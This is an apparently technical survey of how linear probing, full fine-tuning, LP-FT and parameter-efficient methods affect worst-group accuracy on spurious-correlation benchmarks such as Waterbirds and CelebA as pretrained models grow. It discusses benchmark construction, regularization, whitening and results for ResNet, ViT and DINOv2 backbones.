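# How the choice of fine-tuning method affects group robustness as pretrained models grow

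## Worst-group accuracy, the benchmarks and the four ways to adapt a model

A pretrained model is a neural network already trained on a large, general dataset, such as the labelled photographs of ImageNet or the text of English Wikipedia. Practitioners adapt it to a narrower task, such as sorting bird photographs or flagging toxic comments, with a much smaller set of labelled examples. The adapted model is usually accurate on average, but it can still fail badly on particular kinds of example because small labelled sets tend to contain spurious correlations. These are links between a cue and the label that hold in most training examples but are not part of the task. For example, if most photographs of waterbirds have water behind the bird, a network can score well by detecting water. Researchers call this shortcut reliance, and they contrast such cues with core features, which define the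 label (here, the bird itself).

Group robustness is how well accuracy holds up in every group of examples, including those where the cue is misleading. It depends on both the pretrained model and the method used to adapt it, and the two may interact.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the standard example, the Waterbirds dataset, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The label is the kind of bird, landbird or waterbird, and the cue is the background, land or water. About 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. The 4,795 training images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

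Each of those four sets is a group, meaning all examples that share one label $y$ and one value $a$ of the spurious cue, so that $g = (y, a)$. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest accuracy that a classifier $h$ has on any group:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g(h) = \Pr\left[h(x) = y \mid g\right], \qquad \mathrm{WGA}(h) = \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g(h).$$

Some papers give worst-group error instead, which is one minus WGA.

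Ordinary training takes no account of groups. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples. The same average, sorted by group, is a weighted sum:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_g \hat p_g\, \hat L_g(\theta),$$

where $\hat p_g$ is the share of training examples in group $g$ and $\hat L_g$ is the average loss on them. On Waterbirds the weight on landbirds on land is 0.730 and the weight on waterbirds on land is 0.012, so ERM has very little to gain from the second group.

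A classifier that uses only the background and predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water would get 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images right, or 95%. It would get every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong, so its WGA would be 0%.

Real networks do better than this, though by less than their averages suggest. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with ERM until it fitted every training image. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its WGA was 60.0%. The network had fitted the rare training images too, so the low WGA was a failure to generalize to new ones. Stopping training after one pass through the data left the average at 93.8% but cut WGA to 6.7%. Training length alone can therefore change WGA by more than fifty points, so anyone comparing two adaptation methods should check it first. The remedy in the same paper,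 group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the highest average loss on any group instead of the overall average, so it needs a group label for every training example.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the test groups are weighted. The test set has 2,255 landbirds on each background and 642 waterbirds on each, so the background-only classifier would score 50% if every image counted equally. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their training shares, which brings that score back to 95%. Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) count all test images equally in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*. The average accuracies in the two papers are therefore not comparable, but WGA is the same under either scheme.

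Model selection also affects WGA. Many methods that use no group labels in training still use them on a validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate, as Mehta and colleagues do. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of selecting models without group labels. On six datasets, choosing the stopping point by overall accuracy gave a WGA 15.0 points lower on average than the best possible choice, while choosing it by worst-class accuracy gave a WGA only 1.8 points lower.

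In the same paper, Yang and colleagues also found that higher WGA was correlated with lower worst-case precision across the models they trained on representative datasets. A model with higher WGA can therefore find more of the rare cases but also raise more false alarms. WGA is the right measure of whether a shortcut does damage, but it is not enough for deciding whether to deploy a medical classifier.

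### Three other benchmarks, and two kinds of imbalance

Most of the evidence comes from Waterbirds and three other datasets. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) give the training counts for all four in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. These are the counts for the three datasets other than Waterbirds.

| Benchmark | Label | Training examples by value of the cue | |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | not blond | 71,629 women | 66,874 men |
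| | blond | 22,880 women | 1,387 men |
| CivilComments | not toxic | 148,186 without identity | 90,337 with identity |
| | toxic | 12,731 without identity | 17,784 with identity |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | 57,498 without negation | 11,158 with negation |
| | entailment | 67,376 without negation | 1,521 with negation |
| | neither | 66,630 without negation | 1,992 with negation |

CelebA consists of celebrity photographs labeled by whether the person has blond hair. The cue is gender, and non-blond faces outnumber blond ones by 5.7 to 1. Only 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, so a classifier using only gender would be most accurate if it always predicted "not blond". The hard group is blond men, who make up 0.9% of the training set. The test set has only 180 of them, so at 50% accuracy the standard error is almost four points, and small differences in CelebA WGA may be noise.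 With ERM, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

The CivilComments training set has 269,038 online comments, with 7.8 non-toxic comments for each toxic one. The cue is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity (a gender, a religion, a race or being LGBT). 58% of toxic comments do, compared with 38% of non-toxic ones. LaBonte and colleagues merge the identities into one cue for scoring, which gives four groups. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that set the split into training and test data, scores eight identities separately, which gives sixteen overlapping groups. A WGA under one scoring scheme is weak evidence of the WGA under the other.

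In MultiNLI each example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The cue is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. The three classes are equal in size, but 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions. Only 7% of all pairs have one. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained text network, with ERM and got an accuracy of 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

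These datasets are less alike than the shared label "spurious correlation" suggests. Yang and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious correlation by the normalized mutual information between cue $A$ and label $Y$,

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. It is 0 when the cue carries no information about the label and 1 when the two match perfectly. The training counts above give about 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA, 0.04 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for CivilComments. In their own classification, Yang and colleagues list spurious correlation as a feature of Waterbirds and CelebA only. They put the difficulty of MultiNLI down to the rarity of some cue values, and that of CivilComments to the same thing plus unequal classes. So a method that raises WGA on CivilComments may have done so without touching a shortcut at all.

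Class imbalance and group imbalance therefore need separate treatment. A dataset has class imbalance when some labels are more common than others, and group imbalance when some combinations of label and cue are more common than others. MultiNLI has group imbalance but not class imbalance. Balancing the classes also does not necessarily balance the groups. Randomly discarding landbirds from Waterbirds until 1,113 remain, the same as the number of waterbirds, makes the classes equal. But about 95% of each class still appears on its usual background, and the background-only classifier still scores 95%. Worse, the number of landbirds on water drops from 184 to about 56. On CelebA the same operation helps, because it removes only non-blond faces and so roughly triples the share of blond men, from 0.9% to 2.9%. Balancing the groups in Waterbirds would leave 56 images in each, 224 in all. The background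 would then no longer help predict the label, but more than 95% of the data would be lost.

Class balancing needs no group labels and can raise WGA substantially. In the *WILDS* experiments on CivilComments, a small text network trained with ERM had a WGA of 56.0%. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments at equal rates raised WGA to 69.2% but lowered average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.8%. If a comparison of adaptation methods balances the classes for one method but not the other, that difference alone could easily produce a WGA gap of this size.

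### Four ways to adapt a pretrained model

The adapted model is $W\phi_\theta(x) + b$. The backbone $\phi_\theta$ is the pretrained network, which turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers called features. Its weights $\theta$ start at their pretrained values $\theta_0$. The head $(W, b)$ is a final linear layer that turns the features into a score for each class. It must be new because the old head belonged to another task. The four methods differ in which of the parameters in $\theta$, $W$ and $b$ training can change.

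Linear probing (LP) trains only $W$ and $b$ and keeps the backbone frozen at $\theta_0$. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so on a two-class task such as Waterbirds the head has 4,098 trainable parameters. The features of an image never change, so one can compute them once, store them, and fit what amounts to a logistic regression. If the frozen features do not separate waterbirds from landbirds well, training the head cannot improve them.

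Full fine-tuning (FT) trains the head and every backbone weight together, which is about 23.5 million parameters for a ResNet-50. The backbone starts from $\theta_0$, and the head is new and usually initialized at random. Training can build features that the pretrained network lacked, but it can also strengthen the features that detect water.

In LP-FT, as *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) describes it, linear probing fits the head, which then becomes the starting point for full fine-tuning. The second stage updates every weight and differs from FT only in starting with a head that already works. Probing is so much faster than fine-tuning that the extra stage adds little compute, and in the ImageNet experiments the paper equalized compute by running each stage for half the usual number of passes. LP-FT is expected to help because, in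 theory, a random head damages good features early in training.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is a family of methods that keep most pretrained weights fixed and train a small set of added or selected parameters, normally along with the head. The best-known member is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix $M_0$ with $p$ rows and $q$ columns frozen and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

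$$M = M_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{p \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times q}.$$

Training updates only $A$ and $B$. With $p = q = 768$ and $r = 8$, they have 12,288 parameters, about 2% of the 589,824 in the full weight matrix. $B$ usually starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained features. Unlike in linear probing, those features then change, but the update to each adapted matrix has rank at most $r$.

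A fifth procedure, last-layer retraining, is easy to confuse with linear probing because both train only the head. But last-layer retraining starts from a fully fine-tuned backbone and usually trains the head on group-balanced data.

Each of these methods can be used with different training objectives, such as ERM or group DRO, so a fair comparison of methods has to hold the objective constant.

### Two meanings of scale

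"A larger pretrained model" can mean a backbone with more parameters or one pretrained on more data. Mehta and colleagues vary both. Their five ResNets, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, are all pretrained on ImageNet and differ only in architecture and size. They also use some networks in two versions with the same design and parameter count, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on SWAG, a collection of images labeled with hashtags.

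In practice, model size and the amount of pretraining data often increase together. The largest networks in that study come only in SWAG versions, so comparing one of them with a small ImageNet network doesn't separate the effect of model size from the effect of pretraining data.

### The 2020 result and the puzzle it left

In 2020 there was good reason to think that larger networks did worse on rare groups. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models with a reweighted loss, which divides each example's loss by the share $\hat p_g$ of its group so that every group counts equally. On CelebA, they widened a small network (ResNet-10) from width 1 to 96. Average error fell, but worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to more than 60% for the networks large enough to fit the training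 set perfectly. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model too small to fit all the training data. The models that did fit it all had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

Their explanation is that a network large enough to reach zero training error has to memorize the examples its features misclassify, and that training favours solutions that memorize less. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background must memorize the 240 training images whose background does not match the bird. If its features for the bird itself were noisy and misclassified 10% of the training images, relying on them would mean memorizing about 480. Training would then favour relying on the background, and reweighting would not help, because a memorized example has almost no loss left to reweight.

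Simulations on synthetic data support this. Larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority groups were large enough and the cue was informative enough relative to the core features. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better. The accompanying theorem is narrower. It guarantees a worst-group error of at least two thirds for large enough linear models, but it requires, among other conditions, that at most one training example in 2,001 go against the cue, compared with one in twenty in Waterbirds.

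This result is less informative about pretrained models than its reputation suggests, because neither experiment varied pretraining scale in either sense. The CelebA network was small and trained from scratch. On Waterbirds, the backbone was always a frozen ResNet-18, and "size" meant the number of random combinations of its features used in a logistic regression, from 1 to 10,000. The harm from increasing size also depended on the reweighting. With plain ERM, Sagawa and colleagues found poor results at every size, with worst-group error above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) includes this condition when it describes the 2020 finding, but LaBonte and colleagues describe the finding as one about ERM on class-imbalanced data, which is not what the original experiments show.

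Work on pretrained models then suggested otherwise. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reported that under ERM larger pretrained networks either raised WGA or left it unchanged, and LaBonte and colleagues later found gains from size that depended on suitable class balancing. The two bodies of work do not strictly contradict each other, since they differ in the objective, the starting weights and what "larger" refers to. They also differ in which parameters training could change, which has had much less attention. If a larger backbone helps because its features represent the bird better, the gain should appear under linear probing, and full fine-tuning might either add to it or undo it. It remains unclear whether a larger pretrained model helps under every adaptation method or only some.

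## Training only a linear classifier on frozen features

Two linear probes fitted in the same way can differ in worst-group accuracy (WGA) only because of their frozen features. The fits have to match closely, because their details can change WGA by as much as a better backbone does.

### Fitting the probe

The procedure is to compute the features, fit a logistic regression to them and choose how strongly to regularize it.

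The classifier's accuracy depends partly on the patch size and image resolution used to compute the features. Most recent backbones are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches and process them together. A name such as ViT-B/16 gives the size of the network (S, B, L, H and G, from small to giant) and the width of a patch in pixels. Among the ImageNet ViTs that Mehta and colleagues tested, halving the patch width from 32 to 16 pixels raised WGA by about 7 points for both B and L, while moving from B to L raised it by less than 2. Enlarging the image has a similar effect. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *$A^2$*, probed DINOv2, a family of ViTs pretrained on images without labels, on Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures in which the pairing of breeds and backgrounds changes between training and test. Enlarging the images from 224 to 518 pixels raised the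 average accuracy of ViT-B on the harder version from 73.4% to 82.4%, even though enlargement adds no detail.

The next step is to fit the head. Let $z_i$ be the stored features of image $i$, centered so that they average zero, and let $y_i$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, minimize

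$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\tau}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad \omega_i=\frac{n}{2n_{y_i}},$$

where $n_{y_i}$ is the number of training images with the same label as image $i$. The weights $\omega_i$ make the two classes count equally. On Waterbirds each waterbird gets a weight of 2.15 and each landbird 0.65, which, like discarding landbirds, leaves the shortcut as useful as before.

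The penalty $\tau$ is there to prevent overfitting, but it also affects which features the head uses. To see why, describe the features by uncorrelated directions, where direction $j$ has variance $\lambda_j$, and let $v_j$ be the change in the head's score when the features move by one standard deviation along direction $j$. Holstege and colleagues show that

$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

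For the same effect on the predictions, a direction with 25 times the variance of another therefore incurs 1/25 of the penalty. If the background accounts for more of the variance than the bird does, the penalty favors a head that relies on the background. Setting $\tau$ to zero doesn't remove this preference. When a linear head can fit every training example, gradient descent without a penalty converges to the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest $\lVert w\rVert$ that keeps every example's score at least a fixed amount on the correct side of zero, so it also favors high-variance directions.

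Whitening rescales these directions to equal variance before the fit, which removes the preference. On Waterbirds it raised WGA by 13.5 points over raw features and by 23.6 points over standardized ones, which each have unit variance but remain correlated. Standardizing, a routine step in many pipelines, thus lowered WGA by about ten points. Holstege and colleagues first fine-tuned their backbones on each benchmark, so the size of these effects may not carry over to features from backbones that weren't fine-tuned this way, though the argument about the penalty does. Whitening helps only if the cue has high variance. On MultiNLI it made no significant difference, perhaps because negation words are not a high-variance feature.

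To choose $\tau$, Holstege and colleagues try 24 values and keep the one with the highest class-balanced accuracy on validation data, which requires no group labels. Mehta and colleagues keep the settings with the highest WGA. This favors settings that make the head rely less on the background, so their results should be somewhat better than a practitioner without any group labels would get.

The optimizer also matters. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) fitted their heads without a penalty, using L-BFGS, which gets close to the exact minimum. They note that stochastic gradient descent can find very different heads, some with higher WGA, especially if it stops early. Their probe on an ImageNet ResNet-50 had a WGA of 60.2%, compared with 69.7% for Mehta and colleagues' probe on the same kind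 of backbone. Some of that gap comes from resampling, since Darbinyan and colleagues averaged over training sets drawn with repetition, which contain fewer distinct images. Still, the 9.5-point gap is larger than the one between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 in Mehta and colleagues' results.

### The first study of scale with a frozen backbone

Mehta and colleagues compared 18 networks on Waterbirds: five ResNets, eight RegNetYs (a newer family of convolutional networks) and five ViTs. Some networks had more than one pretrained version, which made 28 backbones in total. For each backbone, they trained a head with ERM for 20 passes through the data, tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and averaged over three random seeds.

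With ImageNet pretraining, increasing model size did little to improve WGA. WGA rose from 61.2% for ResNet-18 to 69.7% for ResNet-50, then fell to 68.0% for ResNet-101 and 67.1% for ResNet-152. Among the RegNetYs, it rose from 62.2% for the smallest model to 67.2% for the largest, but the second smallest had already reached 67.5%.

The results changed with backbones pretrained on SWAG, the far larger collection of hashtagged images. Some of these backbones had also been fully fine-tuned on ImageNet before Mehta and colleagues froze them. The table gives WGA for the networks with SWAG versions. The number in a RegNetY's name is its computation per image, in billions of operations.

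| Frozen backbone | ImageNet only | SWAG only | SWAG, then fine-tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 82.1% | 90.1% |
| RegNetY-16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| RegNetY-32GF | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| RegNetY-128GF | – | 84.4% | 87.4% |

For a fixed architecture, replacing ImageNet with SWAG added 10 to 16 points, much more than any increase in size within ImageNet. The best results needed both more data and a larger network. It is less certain that increasing size helps more when there is more data. It appears to for the ViTs, where going from B/16 to L/16 added 1.4 points with ImageNet, 4.1 with SWAG and 9.3 with SWAG followed by ImageNet. For the RegNetYs, however, going from 16GF to 32GF added between 2.2 and 2.6 points with all three types of pretraining. The seeds also vary only the training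 of the head. Each combination of architecture and pretraining data has only one pretrained network, so the reported spread doesn't include random variation from pretraining.

Full fine-tuning on ImageNet, a broad dataset, improved the features for Waterbirds, although fine-tuning is sometimes said to damage features. It had changed every weight in the last column's backbones, and WGA on Waterbirds rose in all six cases, by about 8 points for the two larger ViTs. This may be because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of bird, so a network needs features of the birds themselves to classify them well. Fine-tuning on Waterbirds provides a much narrower signal, because the background predicts the label nearly as well as the bird does.

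Mehta and colleagues compare their best result, 90.1%, with the 89.2% of group DRO. The comparison is useful to a practitioner who lacks group labels for training, but it is little evidence about freezing, because the group DRO model was a ResNet-50 with ImageNet pretraining. The frozen probe reached 69.7% with that same backbone, a little below the 72.6% they quote for full fine-tuning with ERM. The larger backbones did narrow the gap between groups. Average accuracy exceeded WGA by 15 points for the ResNet-50 and by 5 for the ViT-H/14, so the gain was more than a general rise in accuracy.

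### How a probe on good features can still use the background

Freezing the backbone stops it from learning the shortcut in the new dataset, but its pretrained features already encode backgrounds, and the linear classifier can use that information. Darbinyan and colleagues found that a linear layer on frozen features predicts both the label and the background well.

The features of modern models almost certainly contain enough information to separate waterbirds from landbirds. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on DINOv2's successor, reports that a linear probe on the frozen 7-billion-parameter model identifies bird species with 92.4% accuracy on CUB, the 200-species photograph collection from which Waterbirds takes its birds.

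Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured how the two kinds of information combine. They pasted objects onto random backgrounds, 300,000 times, and compared the features of each composite with the sum of the features of the object alone and the background alone. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the composite points in exactly the direction of the sum. The average for ViT-B was 0.91 with SigLIP 2 and 0.82 with CLIP, two model families pretrained on images paired with text, and 0.66 with DINOv2. The scores probably flatter the first two, since the features of such models all lie in a narrow cone and so resemble one another to begin with. To the extent that the sum is a good approximation, the head's score splits in two:

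$$w^\top z \approx w^\top v_{\text{bird}} + w^\top v_{\text{background}}.$$

A robust head would make the second term the same for land and water backgrounds. ERM does not favor such a head when the background agrees with the label in 95% of training images.

Zaazou and Thomas fitted linear probes to each model's frozen features using two versions of Waterbirds. Bird type matched background in 95% of training images in the usual version and in 100% in the other. On the same balanced test set, moving from 95% to 100% lowered WGA from 61.6% to 24.5% for CLIP and from 67.4% to 21.9% for SigLIP 2. The features contained information about the bird in both cases, but the few counterexamples in the 95% version had kept the probes from relying even more on the background.

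A linear head can use the background as a shortcut if it can predict the background from the frozen features. This is true even if the network doesn't encode the background linearly, a distinction that matters more for claims about how networks work internally. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that a successful probe doesn't prove linear encoding. It makes this point about DINOv3, from whose frozen features a regression recovers the positions of objects in generated scenes with an $R^2$ of 0.88.

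### Separating the bird from the background

If both are linearly readable, a linear operation might be able to remove the background. Darbinyan and colleagues tried this in several ways, mostly with the ImageNet ResNet-50.

They first tried deleting individual features. They outlined the bird in every training image and scored each of the 2,048 features by how much it depended on pixels inside the outline rather than outside. A probe on the 100 most bird-dependent features had a WGA of 67.7%, up from 60.2% with all of them. This kind of selection no longer helped after a random rotation of the feature space, so the background must be concentrated in particular features to some degree. For DINOv2, the selection lowered WGA even without a rotation, as its individual features seem to mix bird and background.

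The second attempt looked for better directions. A linear encoder splits the features $z$ into a part $z_y$ that should predict the label, a part $z_c$ that should predict the background, and a remainder $z_n$. A linear decoder then rebuilds $z$ from all three. The training loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(\hat y,y)+\mathrm{CE}(\hat c,c)+10\,\lVert\hat z-z\rVert+50\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z_y,z_c),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy of the predicted label $\hat y$ or background $\hat c$, and HSIC measures the statistical dependence between the two parts. In the original training data the label and the background are strongly dependent, so forcing $z_y$ and $z_c$ to be independent there would be self-defeating. Darbinyan and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on data in which they had repeated the rare groups until all four were equal.

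A probe on $z_y$ alone raised WGA from 60.2% to 78.7%, and keeping only the 20 highest-variance directions of $z_y$ raised it to 81.7%. Fitting probes to parts of the test set, where land and water backgrounds are equally common for each kind of bird, gave an estimated ceiling of about 83%, with a wide margin of error. A linear encoder followed by a linear head is equivalent to a single linear head on the original features, so a much better head existed than the one ordinary fitting found. The encoder needs group labels, though, so it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it when those labels are unavailable.

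In a control that links this result to the penalty, keeping only the 20 highest-variance directions of the *original* features lowered WGA to 51.3%. This is expected if the background dominates those directions, which must be true for Holstege and colleagues' argument to hold.

Zaazou and Thomas instead separate the two by averaging. They place one bird on many random backgrounds and average the features, so that the background part approaches a constant, with random variation that shrinks in proportion to the number of backgrounds. They then train the backbone to produce this average whatever the background is. A probe on the resulting CLIP backbone had a WGA of 92.1% at 95% correlation and 91.8% at 100%. The backbone is frozen when the probe is fitted, but its weights have already been changed. As with the ImageNet round in Mehta and colleagues' study, updating the weights on data without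 the spurious correlation can make a later probe much more robust.

### Worst-group accuracy on newer backbones

The highest WGA on Waterbirds for an ordinary probe in recent work is 92.8%, which Rammohan and colleagues obtained with DINOv2 ViT-G and no group labels. Their results also show the effect of model size more clearly than the SWAG comparison does, because the small and giant DINOv2 models share a pretraining dataset. Two of the tests use MetaShift, which consists of real photographs of animals in contexts that differ between training and test.

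| Test | WGA, ViT-S (21 million parameters) | WGA, ViT-G (1.1 billion) | Average accuracy, ViT-S | Average accuracy, ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7% | 92.8% | 88.7% | 97.8% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7% | 77.7% | 80.5% | 87.8% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0% | 52.4% | 66.6% | 79.7% |
| MetaShift, cat or dog | 56.0% | 76.8% | 59.8% | 78.6% |
| MetaShift, eight animals (worst class) | 63.2% | 75.9% | 83.2% | 90.6% |

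The larger model does better in every comparison, by 6 to 27 points, so the weak effect of size under ImageNet pretraining does not hold for frozen probes in general. But accuracy does not always rise with size. On the many-to-many version of Spawrious, average accuracy was 66.6% for S, 73.4% for B, 81.9% for L and 79.7% for G, the largest model.

Waterbirds now overstates how robust linear probes are. With the same backbone, a probe scores 92.8% on Waterbirds but 52.4% on the many-to-many version of Spawrious. Refitting the head on group-balanced data raises the Spawrious score to 73.9%, so the drop isn't due to a lack of good features.

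Background pixels account for much of the loss in worst-group accuracy (WGA). Rammohan and colleagues cropped each image around the regions that received the most attention in DINOv2 ViT-S, then computed features from the crops alone. With ViT-S features, WGA on many-to-many Spawrious rose from 25.0% to 58.1%. With ViT-G features, it rose from 52.4% to 64.6% on the same dataset and from 92.8% to 95.3% on Waterbirds. The smaller model was better at choosing the crops. On Waterbirds, 82% of its last-layer attention fell inside the box around the bird, compared with 61% for ViT-G. Closer attention to the bird therefore doesn't explain why larger DINOv2 models do better; their features must be more informative in some other way. Cropping also cannot remove a cue that is part of the object, such as gender in CelebA.

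CLIP and SigLIP 2 do less well on Waterbirds at the base size. The 61.6% and 67.4% from Zaazou and Thomas are no better than the result for Mehta and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-50, which was pretrained on far less data. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in how they fitted the probes and constructed the dataset, but it suggests that more pretraining data doesn't guarantee better group robustness. Changing the pretraining dataset also doesn't fix a probe that has no counterexamples to learn from. With 100% correlation, CLIP models pretrained on four different datasets all had a WGA between 19% and 23%.

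Models of this kind can also classify images without training examples, by comparing an image's features with those of a text such as "a photo of a waterbird". This zero-shot approach gave a WGA of 51.3% with CLIP and 50.9% with SigLIP 2. A probe fitted at 95% correlation does better, but one fitted at 100% does far worse. Rammohan and colleagues found a similar reversal with OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an open reproduction of CLIP. It scored 82.1% zero-shot on many-to-many Spawrious, compared with 52.4% for the DINOv2 ViT-G probe, but only 46.9% on Waterbirds. When a backbone is paired with text, the zero-shot classifier is therefore worth running as a baseline before trusting a probe.

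The closest evidence for DINOv3 uses a different measure. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize objects in unusual combinations, such as a skateboard next to a cat. A linear probe on frozen DINOv3 ViT-B/16 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 71.8% on photographs with typical combinations and 63.2% on those with atypical ones. On generated scenes, which allow stranger combinations, the scores were 63.5% and 39.6%, respectively. Across the model families they tested, more pretraining data did not narrow the gap, while larger models narrowed it without closing it. The finding on model size agrees with the DINOv2 results, but the finding on pretraining data is less encouraging than the SWAG results.

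### When the features lack what the task needs

All of this assumes that the frozen features contain the core feature. If they don't, no choice of penalty or class weights will help. The features do contain it for birds and dogs, because both are common in general photograph collections, but the assumption can fail badly for other images. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), probes on one frozen ViT with 307 million parameters reached 96.5% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images sorted by land use, but 49.6% on aircraft models and 2.1% on RxRx1, where the task is to identify the genetic treatment of cells from microscope images. Reading the features from a different point in the last layer raised the average over 18 datasets from 66.0% to 68.2%, but raised RxRx1 only to 2.2%.

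A linear classifier can also do poorly on rare groups because the frozen features lack information it needs. On FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 30.0% for a probe on frozen SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16. Continuing to train the backbone on the satellite images without class labels raised WGA to 35.1%, and using the images' metadata raised it to 36.8%. The probing procedure stayed the same, so these gains came from the backbone. WGA was still poor at 36.8%, so missing features were probably only part of the problem.

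Freezing can reduce accuracy even on everyday photographs. When Gairola and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 ViT-B/16 instead of probing it, F1 rose from 71.8% to 79.8% on photographs of objects with typical companions, and from 63.2% to 74.3% on photographs of objects with atypical companions. Fine-tuning helped more when the context was misleading, which narrowed the gap from 8.6 points to 5.5. On the generated scenes, both scores rose by more than 25 points, but the gap barely changed, from 23.9 points to 22.2.

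## Updating every weight: what larger pretrained models gain

With DINOv3, full fine-tuning (FT) gave better results than a linear probe. Testing whether a larger pretrained model does better under FT is difficult, because changing ordinary training settings can change worst-group accuracy (WGA) by more than twenty points.

### The usual recipe and the settings that matter

Most studies use a small learning rate so that each step changes the pretrained weights only slightly. LaBonte and colleagues, for example, use the AdamW optimizer with batches of 32 examples and a learning rate that starts at $10^{-5}$ and decreases during training. They train for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 epochs on each of the three larger benchmarks.

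Tuning these settings can matter more than changing the network. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the same kind of ResNet-50 as Sagawa and colleagues, also with ERM. They tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, ran each one five times, and kept the combination and stopping point with the highest WGA on validation data. This gave a WGA of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 60.0% and 41.1% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. However, this search uses group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead, ERM's WGA fell by an average of 15.6 points over the four benchmarks.

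Training length is one reason for such gaps. Rare examples contribute little to the average loss, so the network fits them last. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) tracked a small vision transformer during fine-tuning on Waterbirds. Its average test accuracy stopped rising after about 30 passes through the data, but its accuracy on the minority examples kept rising until about the 50th. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in BERT. Its ordinary accuracy levelled off after about three passes, while its accuracy on examples that contradict a cue improved until about the tenth. Stopping when average accuracy levels off is therefore too early for the rare groups.

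A strong penalty on the size of the weights similarly lowers worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on Waterbirds from 0.0001 to 1, ERM could no longer fit every training image, and most of the images it got wrong were rare ones. Worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, although average test accuracy was still 95.7%. Training length matters less on MultiNLI, where BERT's worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with early stopping and 65.7% without it.

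The choice of optimizer may matter too. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients move nearly as fast as the others. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that SGD favors the simplest predictive feature, which is often the spurious cue, while Adam learns a wider range of features. The paper proves a version of this for a two-layer network on synthetic data, with a simplified form of Adam.

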